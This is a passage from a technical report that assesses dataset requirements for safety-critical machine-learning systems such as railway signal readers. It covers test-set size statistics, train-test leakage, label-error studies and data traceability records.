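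*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys related software research on whether tests with higher coverage find more errors, and whether a model becomes more robust when it is retrained with added inputs that raise coverage. The retraining experiments can mislead because the added inputs also enlarge the training set, and more data might have helped regardless of coverage. Much of this research also measures coverage of the neurons inside a network, which is a poor guide to whether the data include conditions such as snow.

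A fairer experiment would compare datasets of equal size. Researchers could build twenty for the same task, with coverage scores from poor to good, and train several kinds of network on each. They would then test all the models on recordings that a separate team had collected in normal operation. If models trained on the higher-scoring datasets failed less often, especially in rare and combined conditions, the result could justify setting a minimum score in a standard. The researchers could also check whether test sets with better coverage predicted the failure rate in operation more accurately.

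If the scores predicted nothing, a standard should require only what developers can already do: list the conditions, explain how they found them, count the data for each and justify any gaps. The MLEAP Consortium recommends similar documentation as a reasonable first step. The researchers would also need to record how many failures came from unlisted conditions, because even a perfect score would offer little protection if most of them did.

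## How large and how independent a test set must be

A test set can contain every condition in the ODD and still be too small to show that a model is safe. If a signal reader makes no errors on 500 images, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Recommendation 44 in the DDS is a formula for calculating such limits.

### The formula in the DDS

Cappi and colleagues require the size of the test set to satisfy this relation with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

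p ≤ q + √(2q·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·ln(1/δ)/n

- p is the model's true error rate, which nobody knows.
- q is the error rate observed on the test set.
- n is the number of items in the test set.
- δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate is higher than the limit on the right.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a signal reader misreads 20 of 10,000 images, so q is 0.2%. With δ at 0.05, the three terms on the right are 0.2%, 0.11% and 0.06%. The developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.37%, which is nearly twice the observed rate.

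If the model makes no errors, the first two terms are zero and the limit is about 6/n. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 6,000 images, and showing that it is below 1 in 10 million takes about 60 million.

These numbers are higher than necessary because the formula has to work for any number of errors. When the model makes no errors, the required number of images can be calculated exactly. A model with error rate p gets all n independent images right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The developer therefore needs only about 3,000 images for an error rate of 1 in 1,000, or 30 million for 1 in 10 million. For the 20 errors above, an exact calculation gives a limit of 0.29% instead of 0.37%. A standard that required the exact method would save developers a lot of testing.

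A more serious fault is that the recommendation doesn't set a test set size. The inequality holds for every n, so any test set satisfies it. A developer with ten images and no errors could correctly report a limit of 60% and comply. The rule requires a particular size only once someone sets a target error rate, which the DDS leaves to each project.

The DDS also wrongly defines δ as the "desired confidence level", although the confidence is 1 − δ. An engineer who wanted 95% confidence and entered 0.95 would conclude that 103 error-free images were enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

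A test that permits no errors will also reject many good models. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a model's true error rate is half that, the model has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 images without an error. Wiesbrock therefore chooses a test size that limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting one that fails half as often as the limit allows. The developer would need about 25,500 images, with up to 17 errors permitted, to pass the better model 90% of the time and a model at the limit only 5% of the time.

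### Whether the images are a random sample

All these figures assume, as the DDS states, that the developers drew the test items independently and at random from the conditions of operation. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that image datasets rarely meet this condition. Collectors usually decide how many images they want of each kind and then take whatever they can find. The usual error limits don't apply to such a collection, and making it larger doesn't help. If engineers record signals only on lines near their depot, a million images won't show how the model performs in the mountains.

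Goldman and Tsotsos accept some exceptions. All the X-rays taken in one hospital over a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided that X-rays change little from year to year. A railway could likewise use its timetable to choose journeys by lottery and record every signal on them. To get enough snow, it could draw extra journeys at random from snowy days and reweight the results. Goldman and Tsotsos's conclusion that there is "little statistical foundation" for testing models on withheld images is therefore too strong for a system with such a well-defined area of operation. The sample would still represent only the lines, weather and equipment of the year in which the railway recorded it.

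### Video frames that resemble each other

Choosing journeys at random doesn't make the frames independent. If a low sun hides a lamp in one frame, it will probably hide the lamp in the next. To estimate how much information is lost, statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between errors within an approach.

Suppose a test set has 300 frames from each of 200 approaches, 60,000 in total, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 150.5, so the 60,000 frames contain about as much information as 400 independent ones. This approximation assumes that all frames within an approach are equally correlated and that separate approaches are independent, though two approaches to the same signal on the same evening may not be.

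This correlation between frames greatly weakens a safety claim. If the model makes no errors, the DDS formula gives a limit of 0.01% for 60,000 independent frames but 1.5% for 400. To lower the limit, the developers would have to record more approaches. A faster camera would not help, because with this correlation 200 approaches are equivalent to at most 400 independent frames.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, deal with correlation in driving data by resampling whole drives. They draw a random set of drives 2,000 times, allowing repeats within each set, and recalculate the model's score each time. The spread of the scores gives the margin of error. This avoids guessing ρ, but it doesn't work for a model that has made no errors, because every resample would also have no errors and the margin would be zero. In that case, it is safer to treat each approach as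 one test item.

### Measured effects of leakage

Correlation within the test set makes a result less certain. Correlation between the training and test sets makes the measured error rate too low, and a larger test set doesn't correct this bias.

Poh and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in NAVSIMv1, a widely used test for systems that turn sensor data into a planned path for a car, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They then split the data again, assigning whole areas of each city to one set, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They trained models on each version and compared the models on 7,941 scenes that neither version had used for training. The models trained on the original version had often seen the same places on other drives.

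The three models with sensors scored between 3.4 and 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not seen the places before. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. The loss was concentrated in complete failures. For example, the share of scenes where a model called DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its score fell by 6.9 points at places that a training drive had passed and by 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original version predicted roads that the cameras could not see.

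Earlier researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no loss of performance there, but part of their test used artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded scenes, two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. There is therefore good evidence that models perform worse in a city left out of training when the data is recorded, as a railway's mostly would be.

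Comparing published scores from before and after a new split is a poor way to measure leakage, however, and an assessor who did so could easily miss it. When each version of DiffusionDrive was scored on its own test set, the results were 87.7 and 85.6, a difference of only 2.1 points, because the two test sets were not equally difficult.

A split that suits one task can leak information in another. In nuScenes, another collection of driving data, splitting by place reduced one model's accuracy at mapping roads by 59%. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) explains that the standard nuScenes split was designed for detecting moving objects, so it separates recordings by time but not by place. Pedestrians will have moved by the next drive, but a model can be tested on the same roads it saw in training. A general dataset standard can require independence, but developers have to work out what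 that means for their system.

In *The frame-level leakage trap*, Woo (2026) studied leakage between frames of an animated film, using models that separate the colours of objects from the light falling on them. Three kinds of network scored 1.6 to 2.0 decibels higher when Woo assigned individual frames to the training and test sets at random than when each scene stayed entirely in one set. Random assignment therefore made the squared error look about a third smaller. With longer training, the difference exceeded 10 decibels, or a factor of ten in squared error. Splitting each scene by time reduced the leakage but did not remove it.

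Exact or close copies are a smaller problem if there are few of them. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports overlap between training and evaluation images in every dataset examined. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the overlap affected 1.5% to 2% of the test images, depending on how a match is defined. If a model had memorised 2% of the test images, a true error rate of 1% would appear as 0.98%, which hardly matters. But if the copies included nine of the ten images of snow, the result for snow would be almost worthless.

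### Rules for splitting the data

Cappi and colleagues warn against putting consecutive frames from one video in different sets. A developer could follow this advice and still move every tenth frame to the test set, since those frames are not consecutive. A rule that keeps all frames from a journey or site in one set would prevent this, and a program could check it from the recorded times and positions.

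Whether to split the data by journey or by site depends on what the railway wants to claim. Trains run on fixed lines, so a signal-reading model will often be used on signals that were in its training data. Developers can split by journey if the railway wants approval only for those signals, but they have to keep whole sites out of the training set if the railway wants to add lines without retraining the model.

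A test on unseen sites is useful even for existing lines, because it can expose a model that relies on a station roof or other background instead of the lamp. That shortcut would usually give the right answer on familiar lines, so testing on data split by journey might not reveal it.

The DDS requires altered copies of an image, such as cropped or brightened ones, to stay in the same set as the original, so developers should divide the data before they make copies. Abbaspour and colleagues describe searching for leaks between sets with perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that change only slightly when an image does. A program can compare these fingerprints quickly, but it would probably not match photographs of the same signal taken by day and by night, so an assessor would also need the position records.

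### Keeping the test set secret

Developers can leak information without copying an image if they use test results to choose a model. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect on 2,047 tabular datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Choosing among models by their test results raised the reported AUC by about 0.040 on average. Training a model from ten random starting points and reporting the best result raised it by 0.045.

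By contrast, rescaling all the data before splitting them, a mistake that textbooks often warn about, changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. A standard should therefore put more effort into controlling access to test results than into whether steps like rescaling come before or after the split. Roth leaves open whether the findings apply to images. The benefit of choosing a lucky starting point also disappeared in datasets with 5,000 rows.

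The DDS requires secrecy until the developers have fully validated the model, and it requires the test team to decide what it can safely tell the training team. It doesn't specify what should happen after a model fails, which is when secrecy is hardest to maintain. Suppose the developers submit 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 64%.

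A standard could prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ among them. With 20 attempts, δ would be 0.0025 for each, and the error-free test for a rate of 1 in 1,000 would grow from about 3,000 images to 6,000. This is a modest burden, but the calculation is valid only if the developers learn only that a version failed. Once they have seen the images it misread, they can correct those errors, so the next attempt needs a new test set. The old images can then go into the training set.

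### From misread images to system failures

Authorities limit how often a system may fail, and a system can often tolerate a misread image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a camera system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera takes 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six.

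The system therefore fails only if the model misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If these errors are independent, a model that misses the sign in 12.4% of images just meets the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which by the same calculation gives about one failure in 20,000 operations. Pai estimates that measuring the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, with δ at 0.001, takes 26,393 independent samples. Showing directly that the system fails in no more than 2 of every 10,000 operations, at the same δ, would take about 35,000 complete taxi operations without a failure.

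The saving depends on the errors in the 12 images being independent. Suppose that in one operation in 1,000 the sun hides the sign in all 12, and that otherwise each image has an independent 10% chance of error. The average error rate per image rises to 10.09%, still well below 12.4%, but the system misses about 10.5 signs in 10,000 operations, five times the permitted number.

Errors by the same model are likely to repeat, because a model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to an identical image. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) reports that a vision model's misreadings recurred on the same elements far more often than independent errors would, though the margin was below the preset threshold of 20 percentage points. Predicting an element's next error from similar elements gave an AUC of 0.827, and adding the element's own history raised it to 0.981. A signal that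 one train misreads may therefore endanger every train that passes it.

Redundant channels, such as the two in the signal reader described by Picard and colleagues, have the same weakness. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) represents shared faults by a fraction θ. In a simplified form, if each channel misses a signal with probability p, both miss it with probability θp + (1 − θ)p². If p is 1 in 1,000, both channels miss one signal in a million when they are independent (θ = 0), and about one in 10,000 when θ is 0.1.

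*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses redundancy to argue that driverless freight trains could detect obstacles by camera at SIL 3, which permits 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If each channel independently misses 4% of obstacles, the module misses 0.16%. With three independent modules and two obstacles a day, the calculated failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

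A very small shared weakness would undo this result. One module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, so the system would exceed its limit if all three modules shared more than about one in 1,300 of those failures. Showing by testing that shared failures are this rare would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles, as many as testing the complete system would. Redundancy can make a train safer, but it doesn't reduce the amount of test data needed unless the developers have other evidence that the modules fail independently.

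Gleirscher and colleagues propose getting that evidence by checking whether the two channels rely on different pixels. This check is indirect, because two channels could use different parts of an image and still both miss a grey obstacle at dusk. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) gives a more direct measure, based on the share of objects in each image that all the detectors get wrong. Another obstacle, Gleirscher and colleagues note, is that the rail standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only for random hardware faults, so they would turn to UL 4600 for the neural network.

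*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) examines a different way to reduce testing, offered by ISO 21448. Developers estimate how often a dangerous condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does, then multiply the two. Suppose a train meets a red signal in thick fog once in 1,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would permit one failure in 100,000 such encounters, and the developers could show that the system meets this limit with about 300,000 error-free approaches in fog. The method works only for known dangers, and developers also have to allow for uncertainty in how often fog occurs and use test approaches that resemble those in service.

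### What testing can support at each assurance level

The table shows how much error-free operation a developer would need to demonstrate each failure rate with 95% confidence. Goldman and Tsotsos list the rail limits, which are for functions in continuous use. Each aviation limit is for the severity of failure that usually leads to that level. The last column assumes that 1,000 vehicles each run for 5,000 hours a year.

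| Level | Highest failure rate per hour | Error-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 5 hours |
| SIL 1, DAL C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 weeks |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7 months |
| SIL 3, DAL B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 6 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 60 years |
| DAL A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 600 years |

These are minimum figures. The hours must be independent, and each must include a situation in which the system could fail. The limits also cover the whole function, including its hardware. Pai points out that aviation has not traditionally applied such numbers to software and relies on rigorous development instead.

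At DAL D, a developer can realistically collect enough data to demonstrate the failure rate by testing alone. At SIL 1 and DAL C, a railway that can record on trains in service could do this, but a company with two test aircraft would find it difficult. DAL C is the highest level that the draft ED-324 covers. At SIL 2, only a large operator could record enough data, and wrong labels could easily outnumber the model's errors.

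From SIL 3 and DAL B upwards, a test set can reveal faults but cannot show that the failure rate is low enough. Railway functions that are needed only rarely, such as a backup for another safety system, are an exception. Their limits are set per use, from 1 failure in 10 uses at SIL 1 to 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4, so 30 to 30,000 independent error-free cases would be enough.

A signal reader works all the time, so the hourly limit applies. If a train meets one red signal an hour, a test of 6,000 independent approaches with no errors would show a failure rate below one per 2,000 hours. SIL 4 requires a rate 50,000 times lower, and the developer would have to justify the difference with evidence from outside the test set.

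## Whether labels can be checked well enough

The formulas for test size assume that every label is correct. Labels affect safety because developers use them both to train the model and to count its errors. If annotators mark distant red signals as green, the model may learn the mistake, and a test set labeled by the same annotators will count the dangerous answer as correct.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a signal reader misreads no more than 0.1% of images, but 100 of the 10,000 test images (1%) have the wrong label. A perfect model would then appear to have an error rate of 1%. A model that reproduced all 100 mistakes would appear perfect, although its true error rate would be 1%. In general, the test guarantees only this:

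true error rate ≤ measured error rate + share of wrong labels

With 1% wrong labels, the right-hand side can't fall below 1%, so the test alone can't confirm 0.1%, and adding more images with equally poor labels won't help. Cappi and colleagues describe it as common practice for developers to inspect the labels of the images on which the model did worst. This takes little effort, but it can't reveal cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way.

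### Label errors in widely used datasets

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that a viewer notices immediately, and could use suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from more than one class.

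The main problem in driving datasets is objects with no label. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated two sets of street scenes (KITTI and Cityscapes) and two of everyday scenes (COCO and Pascal VOC). Several people marked the objects, and at least 11 then judged what each one was. Experts also searched a sample of images for missing objects. In the table, the first column of figures is the share of all visible objects that had no label. The other columns count only clear objects at least 40 pixels high, as a percentage of the original labels.

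| Dataset | Missing, all visible objects | Missing, clear objects | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

KITTI's 41.5% partly reflects a difference in labelling rules, because its creators deliberately left some "don't care" regions unlabelled. But the choice of rule has a large effect on scores. One detector trained on KITTI's labels scored 78.5 out of 100 against the original labels and 27.3 against the new ones. A standard therefore has to specify which objects need a label before it can limit the share of wrong labels.

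Pedestrian labelling was poor even under strict rules. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels and found at least 206 more pedestrians with a missing or badly placed box.

In the large chest X-ray collections, software extracts most labels from radiologists' written reports, according to *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compares two of these labeling programs on MIMIC-CXR, one of the collections, and gives disagreement rates of 39.1% for an enlarged heart and 10.1% for a partly collapsed lung. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that most pipelines label a whole report or study, so a label may not match what a particular image shows.

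Some of these rates are much higher than the 3.3% average that *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reported for ten test sets, including ImageNet's. Researchers still cite that average, but the newer studies mostly cover other datasets or count errors differently, so the difference doesn't mean that labels have become worse.

### How often models repeat the mistakes

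*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the new ImageNet labels to test whether developers can find label errors by looking at a model's failures. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Inspecting failures is therefore an efficient way to find some label errors.

But a typical single classifier disagreed with only 53% of the wrong labels. It gave the same wrong answer as the label for the other 47%, so an engineer who inspected only its apparent errors would miss those labels. Most of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet's training labels, which could explain why they shared its mistakes.

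These shared errors can go unnoticed because correcting them may barely change a model's overall score. When Guo corrected the labels in part of a harder dataset, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Yet 26% of the answers first scored as wrong were right, and 13% of those scored as right were wrong, which is the dangerous kind of scoring error for a signal reader.

### Evidence for the DDS labelling rules

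The DDS's rule on written instructions has the best experimental support of its labelling rules. Cappi and colleagues require experts to define and validate these instructions. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked 864 annotators to outline surgical instruments. Each annotator received a short text, a longer text that covered unusual cases, or the longer text with example pictures. The longer text alone made no significant difference, but adding pictures cut severe errors by a median of 33.9%. The DDS would be more useful if it required pictures of difficult cases, such as a signal half hidden by a branch.

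The same experiment supports the rule that developers must assess their annotators' ability. The odds of a severe error were about 11 times higher for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, than for professional annotators.

Evidence for checking and correcting labels is weaker. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) studied four annotation companies whose senior staff reviewed every image and corrected the labels where necessary. Their checks improved the median accuracy of the outlines by less than 2% or not at all, and most of the severe errors remained. The reviewers were not experts in surgery, so the study does not directly test the DDS rule, which calls for experts to check a representative subset. In the KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality corrections introduced more errors than they removed.

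Experts can at least estimate how many labels are wrong by checking a sample. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) calculated how many expert reviews it would take to estimate the error rate in 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to within 2 percentage points. A standard method needed 4,154 reviews. Their own method, which directs experts to the most informative records, needed a median of 603.

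A margin of 2 points is far too wide for a safety-critical test set. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of labels are wrong, an expert would have to check about 6,000 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes. A railway could afford this, but the check works only if the expert's own error rate is below 0.05%. Radiologists often exceed that rate. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates of 3–5% for their day-to-day error rate, and disagreement near 25% on some tasks.

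A single error rate also doesn't show which mistakes occurred. In the Kenyan data, wrong labels raised a measure of species diversity from 4.94 to 8.16, partly because confusing a common animal with a rare one can add a species that wasn't there. A railway would need a stricter limit on red signals labelled "green" than on green signals labelled "red".

For ambiguous images, Cappi and colleagues prefer manual labelling and want experts to describe the problem in the instructions. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) indirectly supports this, because the automatic method it tests for finding label errors in small photographs worked less well on images that people were less certain about. The method found 39% of the wrong labels on images where at least 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, but only 11–18% on the others.

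Another option is to keep the disagreement as a "soft label". If seven of 11 people see a pedestrian, the label records a probability of 64%. Penquitt and colleagues found that these probabilities broadly matched expert judgements of which objects were clear and which were doubtful. Developers of a signal reader could use soft labels to find images where the right output is "unknown".

Cappi and colleagues support three other rules with reasoning, not experiments:

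- Developers must assign images to annotators at random, because similar images are often stored together.
- They must make an extra check when a series of images has the same label. Someone who has marked 50 green signals in a row may overlook a red one.
- They must be able to trace each label to the person who made it, so that they can look for habitual mistakes.

These rules are plausible and inexpensive to follow. The annotation companies in the 2024 study assigned images at random but did not compare this with other methods. Researchers could test random ordering by giving two groups the same images, one in the original order and the other shuffled. The study offers some indirect support for traceability, because about 20% of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately careless work done for the payment. A developer who knows who made each label can discard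 all of a spammer's work.

### Agreement is not correctness

Developers often report how much annotators agree, because they can measure this without knowing the right answers. Raw agreement can be misleading, as two reviews of ImageNet's labels show. Volkov and colleagues' review found 11.1% of the labels wrong, by Guo's count, and an earlier review found 15.7% wrong. The two gave the same verdict on 86% of images, but two reviews that rejected labels independently at those rates would agree on about 77% by chance.

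If both had given their verdicts at random, at the same overall rates, they would both have called a label wrong in 0.111 × 0.157 = 1.7% of cases and right in 0.889 × 0.843 = 74.9%. They would therefore have agreed 76.7% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

κ = (0.86 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) ≈ 0.40

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.40 means the two reviews often differed on which labels were wrong, even though most labels passed each review.

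Even a kappa of 1 would not prove the labels correct, because all the annotators may make the same mistake. One ImageNet photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper". Non-experts can hardly tell this snake from the American sidewinder, so ten of them could easily have agreed on the wrong species. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label only after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

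Majority voting has the same limitation. If three annotators each misread 2% of signals independently, the majority will be wrong about 0.12% of the time. But if glare misleads every annotator on 1% of the images, the majority will be wrong on at least 1%, however many people vote.

Railways may have a better way to check labels than asking more annotators. If the signalling system records which light it displayed, developers can compare each label with that record. This would expose mistakes that all the annotators made, provided the clocks on the train and in the signalling system agree. Developers would still need to inspect images of broken lamps, because the record might not match what was visible.

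### Labels from AI models

AI models can label far more images than people can, and their mistakes often differ from human ones. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study of difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. In about half the cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own, and in the rest only the annotators were right. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label better than either alone, and that a model alone does better than untrained crowdworkers.

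People may still accept a model's suggestion too readily. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class, the average probability of that class rose by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but they found no such effect in KITTI. For a test set, collecting the human label before showing the model's answer would be safer.

Recent models are also unreliable as the only check. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On difficult ImageNet photographs, this method found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels it rejected were wrong. On a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older model misclassified them, it found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified.

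Using a model's confidence to choose which labels to check has a similar weakness. *Good Enough?* (2025) warns that the makers of some large medical datasets check few labels and assume that a model is uncertain where it is wrong. If it isn't, the mistakes it makes confidently stay in the dataset.

Errors in automatic labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 had a disease. If the automatic labeller correctly labels every sick patient but also labels 10% of the healthy ones as sick, it produces 1,900 positive labels, 900 of them wrong. Measured against these labels, a perfect diagnostic model would find all 1,000 real cases but appear to detect only 53% of cases (1,000/1,900).

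The opposite result is more dangerous. In another of their examples, 3,000 patients are sick, the labeller is right for 90% of both sick and healthy patients, and the diagnostic model is right for 80% of each. If the two make the same errors as often as possible, the model agrees with 3,100 of the 3,400 positive labels and 5,900 of the 6,600 negative ones. Its apparent accuracy is then 91% for sick patients and 89% for healthy ones. (The published figures, 81.6% and 95.2%, come from dividing by the model's answers instead of the labels.)

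Two models are likely to share errors if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's labels. Volkov and colleagues warn that a test labelled by the kind of model it evaluates may measure similarity to the labeller instead of ability. The DDS requires developers to check the whole automatic workflow and assess its quality, but not to keep the labeller independent of the model under test. A standard should add that requirement for safety-critical test sets.

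### What an automatic validator can check

Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, present a dataset standard for medical images with 21 rules that a program can check in seconds.

| Subject | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 6 | A valid description of the dataset exists |
| Images | 4 | Each image has a file describing it |
| Annotations | 5 | The record names an annotator and gives a date or tool |
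| Quality | 3 | A file on agreement between annotators exists |
| Machine learning | 2 | A file lists the training, validation and test sets |
| History | 1 | A list of changes exists |

These rules deal with a real problem. Muthu and Shalen scored four well-known medical datasets on 22 criteria they chose themselves, and the scores ranged from 20% to 39%. The datasets scored lowest on information about who made the labels and how, averaging 8%.

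None of the rules tests whether a label is correct, and Muthu and Shalen acknowledge that the standard enforces the documentation of quality but not quality itself. Their own reference dataset contains chest scans from 100 patients, 89 of them with outlines of lung nodules based on the work of four radiologists. The dataset passed all 21 rules, even though the radiologists' agreement was "poor" on Muthu and Shalen's scale for 27 of the 89.

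The other 11 patients have no outlines because only one radiologist had marked each of their nodules. Their scans remain in the training, validation and test sets, so a developer who assumed that no outline meant no nodule could teach a model to ignore doubtful cases. The dataset also lists the annotator only as an anonymous panel of radiologists. This satisfies VIDS but not the DDS rule that developers must be able to trace each label to a person.

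The validator could do more if VIDS required developers to report the results of an independent label check. Developers would record how many randomly chosen labels the experts reviewed and how many they found wrong, and the validator would calculate the highest plausible error rate. If the experts found no mistakes in 300 labels, the validator would report a limit of about 1% and reject the test set for a claim of 0.1%. An assessor would still have to judge whether the experts could recognise a wrong label.

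## What must be recorded and controlled from collection to retirement

A check of labels or coverage is valid only for the version of the dataset that experts checked. If somebody later corrects 50 labels, replaces damaged files or adds images of snow, nobody can rely on the earlier result without knowing what changed. Cappi and colleagues devote eight of their 44 recommendations to traceability and integrity for this reason. EASA's *Concept Paper* applies configuration management to data, as aircraft engineers already do with software. Under its objective CM-01, EASA expects developers to identify, archive and control every version of the collected data, the three datasets and the tools that transformed the data.

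### Following one image

Suppose a signal reader reports green at a red signal while the sun is low behind the train, and the driver brakes in time. An investigator finds an image of the same signal, in similar light, in the test set. The image was wrongly labelled "green", so the test counted the model's answer of "green" as correct. To find out why the label was wrong, the investigator needs a record from each stage of the image's history.

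| Stage | Record | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Time, position, camera and settings | Which signal the image shows, and whether the camera matches those in service |
| Transfer | Hash calculated on the train and again on arrival | Whether the file changed on the way |
| Preparation | Original file, and the version and settings of the cropping program | Whether cropping removed or distorted a lamp |
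| Labelling | Annotator, date and version of the instructions | Who chose "green", and under which rules |
| Later changes | Name, date, reason and previous value | Whether anyone changed the label afterwards |
| Dataset version | List of the images in each set | Which models used the image, and for what |
| Test | Versions of the model and test set, and the answer for each image | What the model answered, and how the test scored it |

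In this invented case, the hashes match, the cropped image still shows every lamp, and nobody has changed the label. Investigators use the labelling record to trace the error to one annotator, who had marked images "green" when low sun made an unlit lamp look lit. The same person labelled 212 other low-sun images in the test set, and experts find that eight of them also show red signals labelled "green". The model answered "green" every time because it had learned from the same annotator's training labels.

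The investigator can now correct the test result. The model had appeared to make no errors on 6,000 independent test images, which supported an error rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. With nine errors, the upper limit rises to about 0.26%, so the developer can no longer claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The version records also show which other models were trained on the same labels.

Without a record of the annotator's identity, experts would have to recheck all 6,000 test labels and probably the training labels too. The DDS requires developers to keep that record, but it doesn't require them to keep the model's answer for each test image, which an investigator also needs.

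### Hashes, versions and access

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code that changes completely if a single pixel changes. A cryptographic hash therefore reveals small changes but, unlike a perceptual hash, cannot find similar images. Engineers can list the hashes of all the images and labels, then calculate one hash for the list. An assessor who keeps that final hash can confirm years later that a test set is the one the authority approved.

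The developer has to store the hashes where people who can edit the images can't edit them, or someone could change both. A hash first computed when the image reaches the archive can't reveal damage that happened earlier, on the train. The DDS mentions hashes as one suitable way to protect data, and it requires an integrity check after every transfer to a third party, such as a labelling company.

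Developers must also be able to restore or regenerate any data used to train or test a model. The DDS lets them save each prepared image or keep the means to recompute it from the original. Recomputing saves storage but requires more records, such as the version of the image program, because a newer version may round pixel values differently when it shrinks a picture. For random alterations, such as changes in brightness, developers must also save the number that started the random sequence. The DDS doesn't require developers to test whether they can regenerate the data. A standard could require them to regenerate a few hundred images each year and compare their hashes with the stored ones.

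Retraining on identical data may produce a different model. Training often uses random choices and many processors, and small rounding differences can grow over millions of steps. The developer should therefore archive the weights as well as the data.

The DDS limits each person's access rights to those their work requires. It suggests that people who design the learning algorithm should be able to read the final dataset but not modify it. A standard should add that they may not read the test set, since the DDS elsewhere requires it to be kept secret. Anyone who modifies data must log the change and should also tell the users it may affect. If a reviewer corrects 30 labels without the training team hearing about it, the team may train its next model on the old labels.

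These controls are feasible with existing tools. AIthena's *ML DevOps tools for data governance and provenance* describes a European automated driving project that introduced "data cards" (structured summaries of a dataset) and considered software for tracking dataset versions. A data card helps an engineer choose a dataset, but an investigator needs the records for each item in it.

### What the records miss

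A dataset can have perfect records and hashes and still be wrong. The new edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (SCSC, 2026) defines integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered", but a hash can show only that the data are unaltered. In the investigation above, every hash matched and the label was still wrong. Similarly, a change log preserves the reason somebody gave for a change but doesn't show that the reason was good.

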